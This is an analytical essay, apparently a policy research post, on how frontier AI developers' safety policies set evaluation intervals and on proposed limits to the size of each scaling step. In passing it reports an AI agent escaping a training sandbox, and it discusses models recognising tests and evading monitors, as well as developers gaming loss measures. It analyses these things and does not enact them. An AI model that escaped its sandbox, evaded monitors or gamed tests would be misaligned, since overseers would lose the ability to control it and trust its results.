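Anthropic's 4x interval between tests came from an evaluation trigger in its safety policy, a rule that a developer must test again after a stated amount of scaling or time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added a trigger based on a multiple of effective compute to their policies in 2023 or 2024, and all three later removed it. These triggers are the closest the companies' policies have come to limiting the size of a scaling step.

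### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security measures and limits on use. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. It would test for the next level's dangerous abilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

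Anthropic aimed to set its warning thresholds 6x below the dangerous level. It reasoned that training could safely continue during testing because this margin was larger than the 4x interval between tests. But the margin leaves little time for testing. Suppose the last model fell just short of the threshold, and the next run lasts 100 days and uses eight times as much compute, with the same methods. The run reaches 4x on day 50, when testing starts, and the dangerous level, at 6x, on day 75, so evaluators have 25 days to finish. Anthropic later set a target of about a month for a full round of tests. If the tests took 30 days, the run would already be past the dangerous level, at 6.4x, when the results came in.

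The company proposed measuring effective compute by tracking a quantity such as loss on a test set. Since loss does not reflect most of what reinforcement learning adds, only the three-month rule would have triggered an evaluation after a gain like the one from GPT-4o to o3.

Before each training run, Anthropic would also forecast the new model's capabilities, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. The forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board but didn't limit the run. Anthropic therefore had the multiple and the forecast needed for a step limit but didn't connect them, so the interval would have stayed at 4x even if its forecasters had been very unsure about the next model.

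Anthropic anticipated in the policy that a 4x interval might be too long. If a model passed the next level during training before anyone noticed, the company would lock down access to its parameters, consider deleting them, and then revise the policy, perhaps to require more frequent tests. Anthropic also suggested that models at higher safety levels might need a test after every 2x, or a larger buffer.

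### The 2024 revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the trigger of a 4x increase in effective compute but lengthened the time-based interval from three months to six. The company had found that a three-month schedule made its teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late and had used the extra time to improve elicitation.

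The 4x trigger now depended on a pretrained model's performance in areas relevant to the risks. An improvement counted as 4x if it matched what Anthropic would have gained by training the older model with four times the compute. The company planned to measure this on a weighted mixture of data, including coding and science, though it called the method an open research question. This is a better measure than general loss because it is closer to the abilities relevant to the risks. It still excluded gains from post-training, which Anthropic tracked by elapsed time because it could not express them as a multiple.

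Anthropic also dropped the requirement for a 6x buffer. It still hoped to set a buffer eventually, but judged the science of evaluation too immature to predict confidently how large it should be. Anthropic acknowledged that in one area of risk it had never designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the danger was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

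That admission is the best evidence in any of these policies about how far ahead capabilities can be predicted. Anthropic had committed to a scaling multiple more explicitly than its competitors had, yet after a year it could not say with confidence how much scaling separated one of its warning thresholds from the dangerous capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, kept both the 4x and the six-month triggers.

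### What replaced the multiple in 2026

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry.

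The version now in force is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no amount of scaling triggers a test, and the 4x figure survives only in the list of past changes. The company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis in two situations:

- It releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.
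- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from misalignment or from automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy gives no number for "significantly". Both situations also concern models that Anthropic has already put to use, whereas the 2023 trigger applied during training. Anthropic may well test its models partway through a training run, but its policy no longer requires it to do so after a set amount of scaling.

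Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, none of which was specifically about the 4x interval. It said that governments had acted slowly on safety, that some safeguards the old policy would eventually have required might be impossible for one company to build alone, and that if a careful developer paused by itself, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Another reason was that Anthropic had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

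Smaller steps don't solve this problem, because the existing model may already have crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic responded by adding stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it continued scaling. That was reasonable for a threshold it could prepare for, but it wouldn't work for one whose safeguards don't exist yet.

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect, and didn't think Anthropic should slow down like this unless the rest of the industry did. Rigid commitments can also tie a company to measures that turn out to do little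 for safety, and staff may then work to satisfy the wording of the commitments instead of their purpose. The employee concedes that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning.

This is a good argument against listing safeguards years in advance, but a weaker one against setting a testing interval, which requires much less foresight. Anthropic had already lengthened its interval once when it proved impractical.

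Anthropic has kept some conditions for slowing down. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has made a similar promise for when all its leading competitors can make such an argument themselves. It can also pause at other times, and on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

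Under the current policy, a forecast can also be enough to meet a threshold before any model reaches it. The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

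Acting on a forecast like this is close to what a step limit requires, since the company doesn't wait for a finished model to fail a test. But the forecast is about the general speed of progress, so Anthropic can't use it to work out how large a step it could take before its next model acquired a particular dangerous ability.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and official guidance

OpenAI set the shortest interval in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023). It planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version sets no compute multiple. OpenAI now assesses every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier (even if only its own staff use them), and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

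Google DeepMind chose the longest interval. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed to test models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust the threshold. An alert threshold works more like a step limit than a fixed multiple does, because setting it requires an estimate of how far the model could advance before the next test. But the framework doesn't specify how accurate that estimate has to be.

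The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets each company set its own evaluation interval. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must choose trigger points throughout a model's life for lighter tests, such as automated ones. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures, and must describe and justify their choice.

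Signatories must also estimate when they will first have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. This is the clearest forecasting requirement among the rules described here. However, it covers only timing, so a company could comply without estimating how much scaling would produce such a model.

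A risk-management profile for developers of general-purpose AI, written by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. It advises developers of the most advanced models to keep each increase in training compute small and to test after each one. The advice is voluntary, and measuring compute alone doesn't account for improvements in method.

### How often each multiple comes round

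The earlier conversion from multiples of effective compute to months also gives the time between tests. The table shows the results for the three companies' multiples at different growth rates.

| Growth per year | 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 4x (Anthropic, 2023 to 2025) | 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 35x | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
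| 50x | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |

The first two rates match figures that Anthropic used in 2024 for average progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put the growth in training compute at 4.2x a year and the gain from better algorithms at 2.8x, which multiply to about 12x. An informal estimate of 3x for post-training brings the total to 35x. The third rate is Anson Ho's more recent best guess, which also includes post-training.

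On Anthropic's figures, companies would usually have reached the time limit for testing before the 4x threshold. The 2024 threshold counted only improvements in the pretrained model, so the 12x rate applies. At that rate, a 4x increase would have taken 6.7 months, slightly longer than the six-month limit. Under the 2023 policy, a 4x increase would have taken at least 4.7 months, well over the three-month limit. The 4x threshold mattered mainly when a company made an unusually large jump, which can happen in a single training run.

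Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the 4x figure but doubled the calendar interval from three months to six, and the doubling had more effect. Average progress, including post-training, came to 2.4x over three months and 5.9x over six. The revision therefore allowed a typical step between tests almost as large as the 6x buffer, which Anthropic gave up at the same time.

A calendar interval also allows more growth between evaluations when progress speeds up, while a compute multiple doesn't. Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one, which squares the annual growth factor. A rate of 9x a year would become 81x, and Ho's 50x would become 2,500x. At 2,500x a year, a 4x trigger would require a test about every two months, and the six months between Risk Reports would cover a 50x increase, compared with 7x at the old rate.

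Anthropic now expects a doubling of this kind, which is when evaluation intervals based on a multiple would be most useful, but it has moved to calendar-based intervals. The separate analyses between reports should close part of the gap, but they depend on the company's judgement of what counts as a significant increase.

### Testing at 4x and going on

None of the companies' triggers limited how much larger a developer could make its next model. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, a run 64 times as large as the company's last one would have required tests at 4x, 16x and 64x. If each result was far enough below the thresholds, Anthropic could have finished the run even if its researchers could not predict at 4x what the model would be able to do at 16x.

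Such tests are still useful because, as argued earlier, pausing to test partway through a run can provide much of the protection of small steps. But a fixed interval does not depend on how close the model is to the danger threshold. In the worked example, where the threshold is 100, a 4x step from a score of 80 has about a 0.02% chance of crossing it before the next test. From 90, the chance is 16%. A developer that tolerates a 1% risk could take a 6x step from 80 but only a 2.5x step from 90, so a 4x interval would be stricter than necessary at 80 and too loose at 90.

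Anthropic had partly provided for this. A footnote in its 2024 policy allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, to limit further training to less than 4x if a model was only just below a threshold. The limit would last until the stronger safeguards were ready. This is the closest any version of Anthropic's policy has come to a step limit, but it was optional, and the company gave no formula for choosing the smaller step. Anthropic kept the footnote in 2025, but the current version of the policy doesn't include it.

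The same two versions did contain one firm cap. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company could not train another model with as much effective compute or more, and would have to pause any run that reached that level. The cap applied only after Anthropic had found a model that needed stronger security, so it would have stopped the company from building a second dangerous model without adequate security, but not the first.

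### Where the multiples came from

None of these companies derived its multiple from a measured forecast range. In 2023 Anthropic explained why its buffer had to be larger than its interval, but not why the interval was 4x instead of 3x or 8x. Snell and colleagues found a similar figure for predicting emergent abilities, but they published it a year later, so it can't be the source.

When Anthropic did explain a change to its schedule, it cited its staff's workload. Its intervals seem to have depended more on how often a safety team could carry out good tests than on how far ahead it could predict capabilities. That constraint is legitimate, since a rushed test can miss an ability altogether. But it sets a minimum time between tests, while forecast error sets a maximum amount of scaling between them. If a developer would exceed that maximum before it could finish the next test, it has to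 scale more slowly or test faster, and none of the policies dealt with that conflict.

Anthropic's forecasting requirements also weakened over time. From 2024, informal estimates replaced the 2023 requirement to forecast before each run. After each full round of tests, the company would estimate how results might improve by the next round. It hoped to make these estimates accurate enough to rely on when judging risk, which implies that they weren't yet. The current policy doesn't require the company to predict the next model's test results.

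Anthropic may have the data to work out how far ahead it can forecast capabilities. If it followed its policies, then between September 2023 and February 2026 it repeatedly wrote down what it expected from further training and later tested the results. If it compared those forecasts with the results and recorded each model's effective compute, it could calculate how its errors grew with the increase in compute, separately for biology, hacking and automated research. There may be only a handful of usable pairs of forecasts and results, and changes in the tests would make some of them hard to compare. Even so, they would be the first such record for dangerous abilities at a frontier company. The EU's code gives regulators grounds to ask for something similar, because a company that defines its trigger points by training compute has to justify them.

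## Proposed limits on the next model

The triggers in company policies determined when a developer had to test a model, but not how large its next model could be. Several proposals would restrict the next model directly by limiting its training compute, its pretraining loss, its results on several measurements at once, or how soon it may help build its successor.

The quantities that a developer knows earliest tend to be the least closely related to danger. A developer can calculate compute before training starts and forecast loss fairly well, but it usually cannot find out how well a model evades monitoring until the model is finished.

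### Limits on training compute

In February 2023, OpenAI suggested that the companies with the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Regulators could raise such a limit in steps or continuously.

Under a stepwise limit, developers may train models up to a certain size, say 10^26 operations, but nothing larger until researchers have studied models of that size. The limit then rises to the next size, say 4 × 10^26. Each forecast has to cover at most a fourfold increase in size, and it starts from a model that researchers have already studied. Under a continuous limit, the permitted size rises slightly every day, whether or not researchers have finished studying the latest models.

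Suppose a large run takes 100 days and a full round of tests takes another 30. A limit that rises continuously and quadruples each year grows by 0.38% a day. When a developer starts a run at the limit, the largest fully tested models come from runs that started 130 days earlier, when the limit was lower by a factor of 1.6. The forecast therefore has to cover only a 1.6x increase, provided somebody trained a model at the earlier limit and shared the results.

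The stepwise limit requires a forecast over the full 4x increase, and it may not slow anyone down. If the limit rises as soon as the tests end, it allows training compute to grow 4x every 130 days, or about 49x a year. Training compute for the largest models has been growing 5x a year, so it takes about 314 days to quadruple. On average, the limit would delay developers only if researchers needed more than seven months to study each size.

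A stepwise limit also encourages developers to move together. On the day it rises, every company with enough chips can start a run four times as large as before. If a dangerous ability appears abruptly between the two sizes, several companies may have it 100 days later, before anyone has tested the first of the new models. Under a continuous limit, the first model to gain the ability would probably be only slightly larger than the ability requires, although other companies would already have similar runs in progress.

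A continuous limit keeps rising unless somebody intervenes, even when test results are alarming or unclear, whereas a stepwise limit stays where it is until somebody decides that researchers have learned enough. That decision could be difficult. Anthropic's long laboratory trial in biology produced ambiguous results, and companies that wanted to continue would put pressure on a regulator with similar evidence. One compromise would be to raise the limit daily but freeze it automatically when a new model does better on a dangerous-capability test than its developer forecast.

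Better methods weaken any limit on the number of operations. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year, so a limit that quadruples each year would let effective compute grow 40x a year. To hold that growth to 4x, a regulator would have to cut the limit by 60% every year. The regulator could double the limit each year if efficiency improves at the low end of Ho's interval, but would have to cut it by 92% at the high end.

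A limit of 10^26 operations would have blocked Grok 4 in 2025 but allowed stronger models a year later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

A regulator could limit effective compute instead, but would depend on the companies' own measurements of how much their methods had improved. Outsiders can check raw compute by counting chips and the hours they run, and Kaplan stresses that compute may remain the most important resource in AI research. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

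### Pachocki's common limits on loss

A better pretraining method lowers a model's loss, so a limit on loss accounts for such methods without anyone having to estimate their value. Pachocki proposed in November that developers adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

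Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's auditing methods to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to recognise tests more often. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate these models and challenge the safety arguments for them by the time anyone first uses the models. The first limit would lead to a series of later ones.

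Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman expanded on the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The two want common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They mention that OpenAI hurt its competitive position in September by pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. They did not propose a level for the first limit, an organisation to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

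Because loss falls along a regular curve during training, a developer can predict roughly when a run will reach the limit and stop it there. But going further depends on progress in monitoring, however accurate the developer's forecasts are. Forecasts could matter more in deciding how far apart to place the later limits. At the recent rate of progress that Cotra and Denain estimate, it would take about seven weeks to get from one limit to the next if they were 0.02 apart, and six months if they were 0.08 apart. With the wider spacing, a developer could make an advance as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without a new check.

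Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's example partly avoids this objection, since researchers can tell whether a new monitor works more easily than whether a future model is safe. The monitor would still need to work on models above the limit, though its designers could test it only on models below it.

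Pachocki named four difficulties with his proposal himself, which Larsen and colleagues list:

1. Developers' losses are hard to compare.
2. Loss is detached from evaluations that a developer can act on.
3. It leaves out progress outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows how low it can go.

Davidmanheim's objection concerns the first difficulty. Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit on loss per token that didn't correct for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the correction was easy. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

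The correction seems manageable. Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers when comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models, and the main result was almost the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies.

The omission of post-training is more serious. The open-weight models that Ivanov studied gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a fixed loss. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, progress would continue at about half its earlier speed (95% interval 35% to 75%) even if loss stopped falling completely. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect. Companies made these gains while they were also free to improve pretraining, and a limit would give them more reason to concentrate on post-training.

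Larsen and colleagues argue that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the proposed limit. They still support the proposal because an incomplete limit can slow progress, and developers could add limits on post-training later.

They are less concerned about the second and fourth difficulties, which they think affect only when to apply the limit, and they believe companies should slow down now. This is reasonable if the aim is to gain time. But if the aim is to anticipate particular dangers, the second difficulty is the most serious of the four, for the reasons Gwern gave in 2021.

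The size of a step is also hard to judge because the loss floor, E in the scaling law, is unknown. If E is 0.50, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the removable loss. If E is 0.65, the same fall removes 55%. Two developers could therefore agree on a limit of 0.70 but disagree about whether it allows a small part or most of the remaining possible improvement.

### Gaming the measure and storing up methods

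Larsen and colleagues illustrate how a company could cheat with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice this, but a milder version would be harder to spot. If a model gave the correct token a probability about 22,000 times too low on just 1% of tokens, its average loss would rise by 0.10, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

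To detect this, auditors would have to read the company's training code and examine its data. They could also train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden, then measure the loss again. Some cases would remain unclear even with full access. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and either change could raise the model's ordinary next-token loss. Auditors would have to decide whether the company had changed its method to get better models or to get around the limit.

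Kaplan argues that companies could raise their measured loss without weakening their models, at almost no cost. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but that a company could trivially game it by deliberately worsening its score on a known dataset. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cases and the standard to improve over time. Nobody has yet tested these claims with a binding limit, and when OpenAI and Anthropic published model losses, neither had anything to gain by making them look worse.

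A loss limit also leaves companies free to look for better methods, which they could store while they weren't allowed to use them in a larger run and then apply all at once when the limit rose. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, six months of stored methods would multiply effective compute by 3.2 before the company added any chips. A developer might follow a series of small, well-spaced limits and still be tempted to take each step with a combination of methods it had never tried at full scale.

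Theft makes this worse. Stein-Perlman, who would rather limit compute or delay deployment, expects that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole the accumulated methods. Larsen and colleagues would like to restrict research on pretraining methods as well as large training runs. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves something unused that can later speed it up, but that the slowdown may still be worthwhile for the time it gains, especially if governments lift the limits gradually or not at all.

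### Kaplan's additional measures

On 4 December, Kaplan responded to Pachocki's proposal. He welcomed common measures for pacing and said he most wanted them to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, from happening without human oversight. He argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

It misses the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

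| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper one. If he is right, a very low loss is a good reason to stop and test a model, but models with a high loss still need testing.

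His second drawback is that the limit is easy to game. The third is that limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to train smaller models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore shift progress towards a part of training that is both less predictable and less safe. Lorica adds that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time to find better ways of training models.

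Kaplan would continue to track loss, but add three measures:

- the model's general capability after post-training, such as its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

He also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the figures, because outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally.

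These measures are closer to the dangers but harder to forecast. General capability depends on the gains from post-training, and the longest tested forecasts of those gains covered less than a 3x increase in reinforcement-learning compute. The ability to evade monitors may be near zero in smaller models and appear quickly in larger ones, as in Yudkowsky's example of concealment. The speed of research depends on the whole company, including its staff, chips and all the models it uses, so a forecast for one new model covers only some of what determines it.

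A developer also can't measure the abilities of a post-trained model until it has one, whereas it can stop a pretraining run when the loss reaches a limit. A limit on those abilities would therefore restrict what the developer did with the model more than whether it built it. Testing post-trained versions of checkpoints, as described earlier, would provide some of the results sooner.

Someone would also have to decide how to combine the four measures. If exceeding any one limit is enough to stop a developer, hiding a dangerous model becomes harder, because the developer would have to distort every relevant measurement. But false alarms also become more common. If each measure has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%. Requiring two of the four to exceed their limits would reduce this to 1.4%, but would let through a model that was dangerous in only one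 way. Since a false alarm causes delay and a missed danger may do much more harm, it makes sense to let any one measure trigger further tests, and to require stronger evidence for a long halt.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Kaplan suggests using these measures alongside a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

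Amodei's outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still opposes a pause in AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. A waiting period fits that position because companies can keep training larger models but must wait before using each one to speed up AI development.

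The delay could make the next model easier to predict. A new model that helps with research may change the training recipe, which would make past forecasts a poor guide to future errors. During the delay, evaluators can measure how good the model is at research before it starts doing any. Anthropic aimed to finish a full round of tests in about a month, so 14 days would cover less than half a round, while 60 to 90 days would allow two or three rounds or a longer study. At 50x annual growth, effective compute grows 1.2x in 14 days and 1.9x to 2.6x in 60 to 90 days.

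A fixed wait also has more effect as research speeds up. Suppose a company takes 180 days to get from one model to the next, and needs the newest model's help throughout. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by 42%. If AI shortens the work to 60 days, the same wait makes the cycle more than twice as long. With a 14-day wait, the increases are 8% and 23%. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, and may already have planned much of the next training run.

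The rule needs a definition of "much stronger". If the definition were a gain of ten points on a capability index, a company could train five models, each three points better than the last, and never have to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period would prevent this. The wait would then begin at the fourth model, which would be 12 points ahead.

The finished model also poses a risk during the waiting period. Larsen and colleagues describe the result as an overhang of AI capability, since the company has a strong system that it isn't using and could put to work all at once. Anyone who stole the model could use it immediately. A waiting period gives evaluators time to study an existing model, while a limit on training can keep the company from building it before safeguards are ready.

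### A step limit based on forecast errors

Unlike these proposals, the rule below makes the size of the next step depend on how accurate the developer's last forecast was. It is constructed from the evidence in earlier sections, and none of the people named above proposed it.

1. Before training, the developer registers a forecast with an outside evaluator. It names the tests, the planned effective compute, the post-training and the amount of computation allowed per answer, and it gives a range of scores with probabilities.
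2. After training, the evaluator runs the same tests under the same conditions and compares the results with the forecast.
3. The developer uses the error to update its estimate of how far its forecasts tend to miss.
4. The next step is the largest one that keeps the chance of crossing a capability threshold below the tolerated level, given the new score and the new estimate of the error.

The forecast should give probabilities for a range of scores rather than a single score, because the rule depends on the chance of an unusually high result. It should also specify the test conditions. If the evaluator allows ten times as much computation per answer as the forecast assumed, a higher score may reflect the change in the test rather than a mistake about the model.

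The developer in the earlier worked example has a score of 80, a threshold of 100 and an expected gain of 3 points per doubling, give or take 2. It may take a step of up to 6x at a 1% risk, but chooses a step of 4x, or two doublings, and registers a forecast of 86 with a standard deviation of 4.

Suppose that the estimate of 2 points per doubling comes from four earlier forecasts. After the new result, the developer calculates

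new error = √((4 × 2² + e²)/5)

where e is the latest miss in points per doubling. If the model scores 94, the forecast was 8 points too low, so e is 4 and the estimated error rises to 2.5. There are 6 points left before the threshold. The next step, in doublings, is then 6/(3 + 2.33 × 2.5), which is about 0.67, or 1.6x.

| Score of the new model | Miss in points | New error per doubling | Next permitted step | Next step without the update |
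|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 1 too low | 1.8 | 3.5x | 3.2x |
| 94 | 8 too low | 2.5 | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| 78 | 8 too high | 2.5 | 5.6x | 7.3x |

"Too low" means the forecast was below the result. An accurate forecast lets the developer take a slightly larger step than it otherwise could, and a bad one makes the step smaller. In the first two rows, though, the distance to the threshold affects the step much more than the update does, because one result is weak evidence of the size of the typical error. If the developer also raised its expected gain after the score of 94, by averaging the observed gain of 7 points per doubling with four earlier gains of 3, the next step would fall to 1.5x.

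The last row needs a safeguard. A model that scores 78 when the developer expected 86 may be weaker than expected, or the evaluator may have failed to bring out its abilities. Until the developer knows which, it could count the miss as a prediction error but still calculate the next permitted step from 86. That step would be 3x, instead of the 5.6x permitted from 78. This would also remove most of the benefit of deliberately weakening a model for the test.

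A developer would need many forecasts before it could rely on the estimated error. With five forecasts, and assuming normal and independent errors, an estimate of 2 points per doubling is compatible with a true error between 1.2 and 4.9 points (95% interval). From the original score of 80, that range would justify steps from 2.6x to 10x. With 20 forecasts, the interval narrows to between 1.5 and 2.9 points, and the steps to between about 4x and 8x. A cautious developer would use the upper end of the error interval, so it would start with small steps and take larger ones as new forecasts lowered that upper end.

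Frontier companies train too few large models to collect 20 results quickly, but they could register forecasts for smaller models and for checkpoints during a run. Errors from the same run are likely to be related, so ten checkpoints would count for less than ten separate models. The developer could also make several forecasts from each model. After testing the model that scored 80, it could predict the scores at 4x, 16x and 64x, even though it was allowed to scale up only 4x. Later models would eventually reach the other sizes, and the developer would learn how accurate its long forecasts had been without having taken a long step.

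Each dangerous ability would need its own record, and the shortest permitted step would apply. If a 6x step were permitted for biology but only a 2x step for hacking, the developer could take only a 2x step. For abilities on which every smaller model scores zero, it makes little sense to assume a normally distributed error around an expected score. The developer would have to use fine-tuning or hints to find a test on which its models make some progress, or keep safeguards in place.

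The rule gives a developer some reason to be honest about its uncertainty. Registering a very wide range immediately shrinks the developer's permitted step, while registering a very narrow one allows a larger step now but risks a large recorded miss and smaller steps later. A company racing its competitors may care much more about the present step, so the evaluator could set a minimum margin of error until the company's record justified a lower one.

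The developer also controls the model used to score its forecasts, so it could raise its score by choosing tests on which its forecasts were usually accurate, or by stopping a run when a checkpoint reached the predicted result. Outside evaluators would therefore need to choose some of the tests, keep their contents secret and have access to the model during training. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. These evaluators could hold the registered forecasts and score them during the waiting period he proposes.

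If the developer made a major change to its method, it would have to start much of its forecasting record again. For example, forecast errors from models without long reasoning would have been of little use in judging forecasts for the first reasoning models. The developer could register a separate forecast for reinforcement learning, with its own step limit, and widen its error estimate whenever it introduced an important new method. It could also use loss as an early check. If it had predicted loss to within 0.01 on earlier runs and then missed by 0.03 partway through a new one, it would know that its recipe wasn't behaving as expected, and it could stop to test the checkpoint before it knew how any of the dangerous abilities had changed.

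## Models of how much delay pacing would buy

A developer that keeps to small steps will usually reach a given level of capability later than one that doesn't. To estimate how much later, researchers simulate how AI systems speed up AI research, first without a restriction and then with one. The delay is the difference between the dates when the two simulations reach the same milestone.

Most of the late-2026 estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or from other people who used its model. Progress in the model follows a loop:

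1. People and AI systems run experiments and find better training methods.
2. Those methods, together with more chips, produce a stronger model.
3. The stronger model speeds up the research, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Good ideas also get harder to find, which slows the loop. If the help from stronger models outweighs this, progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows exactly how strong these effects are, so the modellers repeat the calculation with many values for them and usually report the median.

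### Four restrictions and their simulated delays

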